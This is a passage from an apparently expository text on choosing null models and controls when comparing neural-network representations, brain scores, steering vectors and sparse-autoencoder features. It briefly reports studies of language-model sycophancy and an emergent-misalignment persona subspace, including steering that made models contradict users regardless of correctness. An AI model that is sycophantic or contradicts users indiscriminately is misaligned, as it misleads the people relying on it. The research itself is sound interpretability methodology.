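The effect on CKA can be even larger. Suppose each network has 100 independent units whose activations have the same autocorrelation of 0.9 over 1,000 inputs. The chance-level baseline d/(n + d) still holds approximately if we replace n with 105, giving 100/205, or 0.49. After a row permutation, the average score is only 0.05. A researcher who compared two unrelated networks on consecutive video frames could therefore get a CKA of 0.49 and conclude that they have much in common.

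### Block permutations and circular shifts

A block permutation cuts one series into blocks of consecutive values and shuffles the blocks, keeping the order within each block. The table shows how this changes the null distribution for the two series above.

| Block length | Standard deviation of the null scores | Distance of 0.12 from zero, in standard deviations | False alarms at the 5% threshold |
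|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (row permutation) | 0.032 | 3.8 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.075 | 1.6 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.093 | 1.3 | 6% |
| Correct null | 0.098 | 1.2 | 5% |

Blocks of 50 come close because values 50 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.005, but they fall slightly short because every cut separates neighbouring values. Longer blocks need fewer cuts but can be arranged in fewer ways, with only 120 possible orders for five blocks. The method assumes that dependence fades within a block and that the series behaves the same way throughout, so that any block could have occurred at any position.

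*Cortical motor activity modulates respiration and reduces apnoea in neonates* applies the method to newborns' brain activity and breathing. It divided both recordings into four-second windows and paired each window of breathing with a window of brain activity from another time. This keeps each signal's rhythm within the windows but breaks the alignment in time between the two signals.

A circular shift moves the whole series by some number of steps and puts the values that fall off the end back at the beginning. It keeps all the autocorrelation except where the old end meets the old beginning. A series of 1,000 values has 999 possible shifts, but neighbouring shifts give almost the same score, so together they provide far less information than 999 independent null scores. The method assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time.

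Trends violate this assumption. Suppose two unrelated series both rise in a straight line, so their correlation is 1. If we shift one by a fraction f of its length, the correlation becomes 1 − 6f(1 − f), which is below 1 for every shift and falls to −0.5 for a shift of half the length. The unshifted correlation therefore always ranks first, and the test gives a false positive.

Slow, irregular drift causes the same error. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten drifting neurons and an unrelated behaviour over 200 trials. The standard regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Circular shifts, phase randomisation, detrending and cross-validation did not reliably solve the problem, and false alarm rates were as high as 100%.

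Harris recommends testing whether a relationship holds across repetitions of the whole experiment, not across time points within one. Two of his tests do this directly. If the experimenter generated one series at random, such as the sequence of stimuli, she can generate many more with the same procedure and compare each with the recorded series. If she has several separate recordings, she can pair the brain activity from each with the behaviour from another. Five recordings can be paired in 120 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/120. Swapping whole documents between two networks uses the same principle.

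For a single recording, Harris suggests a linear shift, which never joins the end of a series to its beginning. It compares the middle part of one series with equally long parts of the other, starting up to N steps earlier or later. With N = 19 there are 39 comparisons, and the test rejects the null at the 5% level only if the unshifted comparison shows the strongest relationship. This keeps the false alarm rate below 5% if the shifted series is stationary. In the simulations, the false alarm rate was just under 3%, and the test detected at least 89% of the real relationships.

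Researchers who compare two networks can often avoid these difficulties because they choose the inputs. If the inputs are randomly selected from unrelated documents or videos and each network processes every input separately, the order contains no information and an ordinary row permutation is valid. Order still matters in brain recordings, because the signal drifts even when the stimuli are independent.

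### Predicting brain activity with shuffled splits

Cross-validation can go wrong for the same reason as a row permutation, and this affected a well-known line of research on language models and the brain. In these studies, a scanner records participants' brain activity while they read or hear text. Researchers fit a regression on part of the data to predict this activity from a language model's activations, then test it on the rest. The regression's accuracy on the test data is the model's brain score.

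In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three datasets. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, had the highest score, and in one dataset it explained all the variance that was not due to measurement noise. They took this as evidence that the brain, like the model, may be optimised to predict the next word.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same datasets, focusing on one in which participants read passages of three or four sentences, with one brain scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentence 2 of a passage could be in the test set while sentences 1 and 3 were in the training set. The signal in these scans changes slowly, so the responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other whatever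 the sentences mean.

To measure how much this helped, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no information about language. It has one column per sentence. Each sentence has a large value in its own column and smaller values in the columns of its neighbours in the same passage. If sentences 1 and 3 are in the training part, the regression predicts a response to sentence 2 that is between theirs. With these shuffled splits, the model beat GPT2-XL in both experiments in the dataset. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

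Feghhi and colleagues then used contiguous splits, which keep each passage entirely in either the training part or the test part. The model without language can now predict only the average response, because it has no training data for any column of a test passage. The ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed. Early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. Across layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.929 in one experiment and −0.764 in the other. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent points, but the reversal occurred in both experiments.

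Contiguous splits are harder than shuffled ones because the regression has to generalise to new passages, and this may lower a score that partly reflects real language processing. But even a high score is poor evidence of language processing if a model without language can beat it.

The effect of shuffling varied by dataset. In recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, shuffled and contiguous splits ranked the layers similarly, with a correlation of 0.622. In a third dataset, where participants listened to stories, shuffled splits led the model without language to explain more than 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL. GPT2-XL did no better than chance on this dataset when the splits were contiguous.

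Contiguous splits do not remove every nuisance factor. With these splits, GPT2-XL explained about 3.4% of the variance in the passage data, while sentence position, sentence length and word embeddings that ignore context together explained about 3.2%. Every passage has a first sentence, so a response to position carries over from training passages to test passages. A permutation that swaps whole passages with the same number of sentences would keep position in the null, because first sentences would always replace first sentences, but it would not keep sentence length.

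Feghhi and colleagues note that the gap between GPT2-XL and simple features might be larger in datasets with more recordings per person. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) used such a dataset in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, with three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They compared 22 language models, scoring the predictions on held-out data in five rounds. Untrained versions of the models, run for comparison, aligned very poorly with brain activity.

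This is some evidence that autocorrelation isn't the whole explanation, since untrained models were given the same overlapping text. The evidence is weaker if the untrained models' activations change less smoothly from word to word than those of trained models. The models had 50 words of context, so nearby words share most of their context. Held-out data therefore protect against autocorrelation only if each held-out part is a continuous stretch of the audiobook.

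Raugel and colleagues also found that deeper layers align best with later brain responses. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best alignment was 0.99 across nine layers, with a p-value below one in a million. That p-value treats the layers as independent. Adjacent layers have similar activations, so their best times would probably change gradually even without any connection to depth, and a gradual change over nine points can easily produce a high correlation. The agreement among the nine models is better evidence, although all of them were compared with the same three people.

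### Oscillations that are not there

Autocorrelation can also create patterns in a single representation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, and researchers often plot the first few components to see how activity changes over time. Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that PCA of smooth data yields oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates, a finding Dyer and Kording discuss in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023). Small shifts in time between otherwise similar signals also produce oscillating components.

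The reason lies in the covariance between time points. In a stationary series it depends only on the number of steps between them, so write it as c(s) for s steps. If we treat the T time points as a circle and multiply the covariance matrix by a cosine wave with k cycles, we get

Σₛ c(s) · cos(2πk(t + s)/T) = λₖ · cos(2πkt/T), with λₖ = Σₛ c(s) · cos(2πks/T)

The sine terms cancel because c(s) is symmetric. Multiplying the wave by the covariance matrix therefore only scales it by λₖ, so the wave is an eigenvector of that matrix and hence a principal component. This holds for any stationary series on a circle. In smooth data λₖ is largest for slow waves, so the first components look like slow oscillations and later components look like faster ones.

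Random walks produce similar waves, which matters for networks because training moves them in many small steps. In a long random walk with many dimensions, component k follows a cosine with k half-cycles and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first two components therefore account for 61% and 15%, which could look like simple structure. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola that turns halfway through the walk. This turning point could easily be mistaken for a change in what the network is learning.

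Shuffling the time points cannot reproduce these waves, because it removes the smoothness that causes them. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* describes this problem in studies of whether attention moves rhythmically between objects. Many of these studies tested for rhythm against time-shuffled data, which have no temporal structure. Any series with temporal structure can therefore stand out, even if it isn't rhythmic.

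A suitable null uses surrogate data with the same smoothness as the real data. One way to make them is phase randomisation, which splits a series into waves, gives each a random starting point and adds them up again. *Towards a new approach to reveal dynamical organization of the brain* notes that this preserves the autocorrelation and the power spectrum (the strength of each frequency). Using the same random phases for all series also keeps the covariance between them, while separate phases destroy it. To decide how many components to keep, *Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* used a refined version to make 500 surrogate datasets and compared the variance of their components with that of the real data's components. If the surrogates produce the same wave patterns as the real data, those patterns are not evidence of anything beyond smoothness.

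However, phase randomisation also preserves any real rhythm, which appears as a peak in the power spectrum, so this is another case of the Narcissus effect. A test for a rhythm should use surrogates that are smooth but have no peak, such as series simulated from the lag-one autocorrelation alone. For a training trajectory, which is not stationary, simulated random walks with steps of the same size are a better choice.

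Researchers may need several attempts to find the right null. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* recounts a long dispute over jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotations in neural activity. In its account, Churchland and colleagues first shuffled the data to rule out rotations that jPCA would find in any sufficiently varied responses. Michaels and colleagues found that these shuffles did not separate trivial rotations from real ones, and proposed a shuffle that preserves the covariance between neurons. Later researchers objected that the earlier shuffles destroyed the data instead of testing for triviality. The structure remained significant under the more complex shuffle they designed.

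When there is no matched null, independent measurements can help. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots the training of small transformers with PCA and warns that turning points may be artefacts. It treats the pattern in its plots as meaningful only because the networks' errors on unfamiliar data follow the same trend.

The shape of a pattern can also help show whether smoothness alone produced it. In *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a network trained on nuclear physics learned a vector for each number of protons, and the first two components of these vectors separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness cannot explain this split, because the pattern reverses with each added proton, and such fast changes carry the least variance in smooth data. The slower periodic patterns in the same components are harder to tell from phantom oscillations.

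## Choosing random directions and subspaces to compare against

Some claims are about single directions rather than whole representations, for example that two concept directions are aligned or that a direction lies in a certain subspace. A direction is one vector, so it has no rows to shuffle or shift in time. Researchers instead have to generate other directions to compare it against, and the result can depend entirely on how they generate them.

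The score for two directions is usually their cosine. For a direction v and a subspace with k dimensions, it is the share of v's squared length that lies in the subspace:

share = ‖Qᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

where the columns of Q are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The overlap of two such subspaces is the same quantity averaged over the k basis vectors of one of them, ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / k. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

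The table lists four kinds of null directions, starting with the kind that keeps least.

| Null directions | What they keep | What they destroy | Claim they can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic vectors | The number of units | All structure in the activations | The overlap is larger than for arbitrary directions in a space of this size |
| Vectors in the leading principal components | The subspace with most of the variance | Differences in variance within it, and everything outside it | The overlap is larger than a common location in this subspace would produce |
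| Covariance-matched vectors | The variance in every direction | The labels and any structure beyond the covariance | The overlap is larger than for unrelated directions in this layer |
| Directions refitted after randomising labels or signs | The examples and the fitting procedure | The link between labels and examples | The overlap depends on the labels |

### Isotropic directions

In a layer with thousands of units, isotropic subspaces are almost perpendicular to one another, as single isotropic vectors are. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) drew random low-dimensional subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions and found an average angle of 88.7° between them. Nearly any real structure will therefore show more alignment than this null model predicts.

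Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave a language model the same response under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Nadaf used the differences in activations to find a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four domains, including code and sports. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.513. For isotropic random subspaces, the expected overlap is k/d, here 4/5,120 or about 0.00078, so the observed overlap is 657 times as high.

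But subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, had an overlap of 0.801, more than 1,000 times the isotropic value. The factor of 657 therefore does not show that persona is unusually consistent across domains, and a permutation test did not find more sharing for persona than for style. Nadaf replies that style should score high because formal and casual language differ similarly in every domain. The overlap between the shared persona and shared style subspaces is more relevant, and it was only 0.182. This is still over 100 times the isotropic value, although Nadaf reasonably counts it as evidence that the two subspaces are mostly distinct.

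### Directions that follow the layer's variance

Drawing the random vectors from the leading principal components makes the comparison stricter. Within eight components, the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35, so the cosine of 0.30 between the truth and politeness directions is ordinary. With 100 components, it looks unusual. The result depends on how many components we choose, and the null weights them all equally.

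Covariance-matched vectors make this choice unnecessary. They come from a normal distribution with the covariance matrix of the layer's activations, so the spread of their cosines depends on that matrix's participation ratio.

This null suits directions computed as a difference of means. Suppose a researcher randomly labels n sentences "true" and n others "false", then subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. Each average has covariance Σ/n, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so the difference has covariance 2Σ/n. If n is large, these differences have the same distribution as covariance-matched vectors, apart from their length, which a cosine ignores.

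Directions from a trained classifier can behave quite differently. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, multiplies the difference of means by Σ⁻¹. When the labels are random, the resulting directions have covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, so they vary most along the axes where the activations vary least. A covariance-matched null would be wrong for these directions, and shuffling the labels and refitting the classifier is safer.

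### Refitting after shuffling the labels

To apply this null to the truth direction, the researcher shuffles the truth labels, repeats the whole fitting procedure, and computes the cosine with the unchanged politeness direction. A small p-value means that the alignment depends on which sentences have which label, though the labels may still stand for something other than truth.

Suppose 70% of a researcher's true sentences are polite but only 30% of her false ones are. The average activations of true and false sentences then differ by 0.4 times the average difference between polite and impolite sentences, even if the network does not represent truth. Shuffling the truth labels across all sentences makes politeness about equally common in both groups, so the null lacks this nuisance factor. She can keep it by shuffling the labels separately within the polite and impolite sentences, which preserves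 the 70% and the 30%.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studied directions that separate a language model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Models usually judge their own correct answers to be correct, so such a direction might represent the model's judgement instead. On answers where correctness and the model's judgement disagreed, directions fitted on correctness alone ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above correct answers that it judged wrong, in all eight tests across subject areas. The paper also used shuffled labels and random directions of equal length as controls, but neither control can distinguish correctness from the model's judgement when the two usually agree.

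When comparing two large sets of directions, researchers can leave the directions unchanged and shuffle only the pairing between the sets. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares the directions of 200 class names with the visual directions of the classes they name, and its null reassigns classes to words. Shuffling preserves the geometry of both sets, so a score that is high relative to this null supports the claim that the directions match concept by concept.

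### Three nulls for one steering vector

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The preprint *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested whether a steering vector changes behaviour more than other directions do. The vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. It was the average, over many pairs of answers, of the activations for the desired answer minus those for the undesired one.

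Luo and colleagues compared the steering vector with 320 directions from each of three null families. The sign-randomised family flips the signs of a random selection of the differences before averaging them. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they scaled each vector to change the output probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The steering vector had an effect of 4.23 on the preference for the desired answer.

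| Null family | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws above 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of the cosine with the steering vector | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

With the threshold of 0.01 they had set in advance, the vector passed against the first two families and failed against the sign-randomised one. It failed narrowly, because four draws exceeded the vector's effect and it would have passed with two. The full test also required the effect to hold for nearly all test items. The vector failed this part against every family, but the power of this part is unknown.

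The standard deviation of 0.34 in the second row also implies that about 90% of the steering vector's squared length lies in the eight components. This is because the squared cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction in those components averages one eighth of the fraction of the vector's squared length that lies in them. The family is a demanding comparison because its directions come from a small subspace that nearly contains the steering vector.

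### Why sign-randomised directions stay aligned

All four sign-randomised draws that beat the steering vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were close copies. To see how random flips can produce them, write dᵢ for the difference in pair i, d̄ for the average difference, and εᵢ for a random sign. The flipped average (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢdᵢ has the covariance

(1/n) · (C + d̄d̄ᵀ)

where C is the covariance of the differences around their average. The term d̄d̄ᵀ adds variance along the observed direction, so the null directions tend to point that way or the opposite way.

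Luo and colleagues summarise the effect with

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the observed direction with length 1 and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A measures how much of a typical difference lies along the average one, and it approximates the standard deviation of the cosine between flipped and observed directions. More pairs do not help, because flipping shrinks the component along u and the total length by about the same factor, √n. For this steering vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation 0.58. In 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

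In the extreme case, all the pairs have the same difference, so every flipped average points either along the steering vector or directly against it. After rescaling, about half of the null vectors are identical to the steering vector, so the p-value is around 0.5 even though the direction is perfectly consistent across pairs.

The rescaling discards the evidence that the differences agree. With 100 identical differences, a typical flipped average is only a tenth as long as the observed one, so a test based on length would easily detect the agreement. The same flips can therefore work well for testing whether pairs agree on a direction, as in Huang and colleagues' study of retrievers, but badly for testing whether that direction has a special effect.

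The p-value is still valid despite this alignment. If either answer in each pair could equally well have been the desired one, the observed vector and its flipped copies are exchangeable, so the ranking is fair however similar they are. But the test has little power when the comparison directions resemble the observed one, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the vector is unspecific. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value, since neither requires further runs of the model.

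Exchangeability is a separate problem. In the pairs used to compute the vector, every desired answer began with "No" and every undesired one with "Yes". The differences within pairs would therefore be consistent even if the vector only favoured "No", and sign flips would break up that consistency too. So even if the vector had passed the test, that would not have shown that it concerns sycophancy.

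Luo and colleagues ran a more direct check, using questions on which the user was sometimes wrong and sometimes right. They tested two models with two ways of scoring. Steering improved scores when the user was wrong in all four cases, but lowered scores when the user was right in three of them. This suggests that the vectors often made the models contradict users whether or not the users were right.

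### How much a steering control can show

The 960 null directions also indicate how closely a direction must match the steering vector to have a similar effect. Directions whose cosine with the steering vector was near zero had 29% of its effect on average, those near 0.30 had 73%, and those near 0.69 had 91%. A steering vector that beats isotropic directions therefore supports the claim that direction matters, but not that exactly this direction is needed. The averages combine three families of directions that differ in other ways, and they describe one behaviour in one layer of one model.

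The choice of control also changed the conclusion in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). In a Qwen model, a vector for a word task had a normalised effect of 0.544, against 0.175 for a random direction of equal length. Compared only with the random direction, the vector would have looked specific to its task, but three structured directions of the same length had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. In a Llama model, the task's vector had an effect of 0.824, and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085.

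Random directions can have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of the story events under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest steering strengths. The steering effects were still significant compared with this control, but the paper acknowledges that a single random direction is a limited control.

Steering vectors can also do well against stronger controls. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven behaviours in four models and reports that steering vectors substantially outperformed random directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions matched for their effect on unrelated outputs. In such comparisons, it matters whether a vector beat the average effect of the shuffled directions or their largest effects. About half of sign-randomised directions point away from the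 steering vector, so their average effect can be small even when some are nearly as effective as the vector itself.

### When the covariance-matched null saturates

In models where a few units have very large activations, a null that preserves the covariance also preserves those units' dominance. Reblitz-Richardson found this when comparing directions for moral concepts in three language models (*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, 2026 preprint).

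| Model | Variance in the largest unit | 95th percentile of the null cosine | Participation ratio | Participation ratio after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.995 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.90 | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |

In the Qwen model, two directions would need a cosine above 0.995 to be significant, so the test can hardly detect anything. The null is accurate in that unrelated directions in these activations do have cosines that high, but the raw cosine mostly measures the dominant units. A large p-value here is not evidence that two concepts are separate.

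One unit has 59% of the variance, but if the others shared the rest equally, the null's 95th percentile would be only about 0.7, so that unit alone could not saturate the null. A participation ratio of 1.0 means nearly all the variance lies along one direction. If the figures describe the same activations, many of the other units must vary with the highest-variance unit.

### Standardising and what it changes

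Reblitz-Richardson's main fix is to subtract the mean from each unit's activations, divide by their standard deviation, and then recompute both the directions and the null. The standard deviations come from activations at the same kind of token position, excluding the special tokens that attract extreme values. In OLMo-3, where no unit dominates, standardising did not change the conclusions, as expected if the fix does no harm.

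However, standardising the units changes the similarity being measured as well as the null. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) in a two-unit layer have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98. If the first unit has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1, the standardised directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Both results are correct, but a researcher who reports only the standardised result has not shown that the directions are perpendicular in the activations the network uses.

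The effect on the kinds of results that get published can be large. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, studied a test that uses cosines to measure social bias in word vectors, such as whether male names are closer than female names to words about careers. They applied whitening, a stronger transformation that also removes the correlations between units. Over 30% of the 70 combinations of model and test gained or lost significance, and effects moved in both directions. The test gets its p-values by regrouping the same words before and after whitening, so these changes came from the cosines.

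One reply to this objection is that there is no special reason to prefer the raw geometry. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, another single-author preprint, points out that any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations can leave the model's predictions unchanged, provided the following layers compensate for it. Cosines and distances depend on which of these equivalent versions training happened to produce. This weakens the case for raw and standardised cosines equally.

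Two reasonable repairs can lead to opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of a direction for refusing requests lies in a subspace for moral concepts. After standardising, the refusal direction scored 0.20, above the controls at 0.10. With the dominant units removed instead, it scored 0.21, below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment of the null can settle this disagreement, and recommends changing the prompt format or measuring at another token. At some tokens, though, directions known to be related also score below the null, so this needs a separate check. If the repairs agree, reporting the raw and standardised results together makes the conclusion much more convincing.

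### Matching the size of changes in word probabilities

Subspaces can overlap merely because they involve the same coordinates. Picozzi compared the main ways small changes in activations alter a model's next-word probabilities. Each is a list of numbers, one per word, giving the change in that word's probability. The subspaces spanned by the six leading lists had an overlap of 0.698 between models from different families.

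Shuffling the words gave a null overlap of only 0.025, but that null doesn't account for some words' probabilities changing far more than others. Suppose the six leading directions of change in both models involve only the same six words. Six independent directions span a six-dimensional space, so the two subspaces are identical regardless of which words rise and fall together.

Picozzi therefore used a magnitude-matched null, which keeps the size of each word's probability change and randomises only the direction. The average overlap under this null was 0.636, so only 0.063 of the observed 0.698 remained, or about 9% (the rounded figures differ by 0.062). The 95% confidence interval for this remainder is 0.056 to 0.070. The remainder could have been at most 0.364 (1 − 0.636), and 0.063 is about 17% of that, so the 9% is low partly because the overlap under the null is already high.

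Picozzi attributes the other 91% to the models' similar output distributions, so whether it counts as shared structure depends on the claim. A null that keeps the sizes would hide much of the evidence that models make similar predictions, as in the Narcissus effect. But if the claim is that models share structure beyond their predictions, the sizes are a nuisance factor and only the remaining 0.063 counts as evidence. This remainder was slightly larger between models of the same family (0.088) than between families (0.064).

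### When a shared mean reverses the sign

A matched null cannot correct every misleading score. Word vectors in language models tend to point in a common direction, and *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that most cosines between them are positive in almost all models. Picozzi compared how models arrange the vectors they use to turn final activations into word probabilities. In one model, word pairs with high raw cosines in any of the other models tended to have low ones. Subtracting the mean vector from all the word vectors removed this reversal and raised average agreement between model families from 0.498 to 0.885.

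A large mean shared by all vectors can reverse the order of their cosine similarities. Suppose that in one model, two related words have the vectors (0, 3, 1) and (0, 3, −1), with a cosine of 0.80, and two unrelated words have the vectors (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5), with a cosine of 0. A second model has the same vectors, except that the first entry is 10 for every word. The related pair now has a cosine of 0.982 and the unrelated pair 0.998. The shared entry brings both cosines close to 1, but the related pair's is lower because their other entries are larger.

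Shuffling the words of one model keeps its mean and its cosines, so such a negative agreement could well be significant in a permutation test. The p-value would be correct, but the sign would mislead anyone interested in meaning. Subtracting the mean before computing the cosines fixes this. Scores based on covariance do not need this step, and Picozzi's remainder of 0.063 was the same with and without the mean.

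## Using untrained networks and surrogate data to isolate what was learned

Researchers often claim that a network learned some structure, such as a set of features that stand for concepts. The null model for this claim should remove the effects of training and keep everything else that could produce the structure, mainly the architecture, the inputs and the scale of the weights. Outperforming random directions does not establish the claim, because even a network with random weights passes on structure from its inputs, as the two untrained layers with the same images did.

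### Scoring the features of a sparse autoencoder

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied nulls of this kind to a popular method for finding features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

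x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Here x is the activation vector for one token, b is a constant vector, dⱼ is a learned direction, and aⱼ is the activation of the corresponding hidden unit, or latent. Heap and colleagues usually gave an SAE 64 times as many latents as the layer had units, so a layer of 512 units would need an SAE with 32,768 latents. They let 32 latents be active for each token. Researchers hope that each latent responds to a single concept.

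There are too many latents to examine by hand, so a language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short explanation, such as "mentions of courts". To test the explanation, researchers give a language model passages with some tokens marked and ask whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than a wrongly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect explanation.

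### Five versions of the same network

Heap and colleagues studied Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs on five versions of each model.

| Version | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Everything | Nothing |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The text, the architecture, the trained token vectors, and the mean and variance of every other weight matrix | Everything else that the other layers learned |
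| Re-randomised throughout | The text, the architecture, and the mean and variance of every weight matrix | Everything else that the network learned |
| Initial weights | The text and the architecture | All training, including its effect on the scale of the weights |
| Noise embeddings | The architecture and the trained weights after the embeddings | The link between tokens and vectors, since every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

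In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained network and the three randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control's scores stayed near 0.5. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of randomised networks about as well as those of trained ones, and often did much worse on the control.

A researcher who used only the noise control would conclude that the SAE had found meaningful features. Using random weights would instead lead them to conclude that the score was no evidence of learning. These conclusions are compatible because the two controls test different things. The noise control removes the information in the text but leaves the training in place, so beating it shows that the latents respond to the text. Testing whether training mattered requires the random weights.

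The overlap was smaller in small models. In Pythia-70M, the randomised versions had relatively low scores. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found in 2023 that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to explain. But they always scaled the SAE with the layer, so their comparison across sizes cannot separate the effect of a larger network from that of a larger SAE.

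### Why random networks get good scores

Part of the answer is that a random layer preserves sparse structure. Suppose x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of features, only a few of them large at once, and D packs them into a shorter vector. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The features are the same, and only their directions have changed, from the columns of D to the columns of WD. An SAE can learn the new directions much as it would have learned the old ones.

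Random nonlinear layers may even add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues fed an untrained two-layer network with artificial sparse data and with Gaussian data of the same mean and variance. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to describe the sparse inputs than the Gaussian ones. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, so the outputs were fairly sparse with either kind of input. They leave open which of these effects matters more in transformers.

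Text is sparse in that each position holds only one of tens of thousands of tokens. A random network probably gives the token "file" similar activations wherever it occurs, so one SAE latent can represent it. The explanation "the token 'file'" is then easy to write and check. Critics of the result argue that this is why random networks score well, and that we can infer little from it about the more complex latents of trained networks. Many latents in Bricken and colleagues' random transformer also responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

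Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. For each latent they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest passages. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised networks it was generally lower and did not rise, which suggests that their latents remained tied to one or a few tokens.

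High entropy alone does not prove that a latent is abstract. Latents in the noise control also had high entropy in every layer, because a token without a fixed vector cannot have its own latent. Their explanations were no better than guesses, whereas latents in the later layers of trained networks had both high entropy and good explanations. A fairer test of learning would compare the explanation scores of trained and random latents with the same entropy, so that the null also matches the trained latents in how specific they are to single tokens.

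The random-weight null can give a clear result when the inputs don't already contain the features. According to Heap and colleagues, a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. A knight fork, for example, involves several pieces, and no single input token represents it.

### A baseline without sparse features

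Another baseline is to keep the trained network but replace the SAE with k-means clustering, which represents each activation vector by the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. This amounts to an SAE with one active latent. In an informal experiment posted online, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance in two layers of Pythia-70M, comparable to basic SAEs, though better SAEs often exceed 90%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that activations are sums of many sparse features, since clustering does nearly as well.

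The experimenter also tried random Gaussian data and got 70–85% explained variance, but warned that the code was unchecked. Isotropic data could not give this result, because choosing among 16,384 clusters provides only 14 bits of information about 512 numbers. That limits the explained variance to 1 − 2^(−2 × 14/512), or about 4%. If the reported figure is right, the Gaussian data must have had most of its variance in a few dimensions, as activations often do. K-means could then explain much of the variance in any data with such a covariance, even data without clusters.

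### When random weights are a poor null

The initial weights can be a misleading null, even though training started from them, because a difference between a trained network and its initial state may reflect only a change in the scale of the weights. In Heap and colleagues' larger models, the initial network resembled the trained one less than the re-randomised versions did, most clearly in the total size of the latents' activations. Heap and colleagues suggest that this happened because training had changed the scale of the weights.

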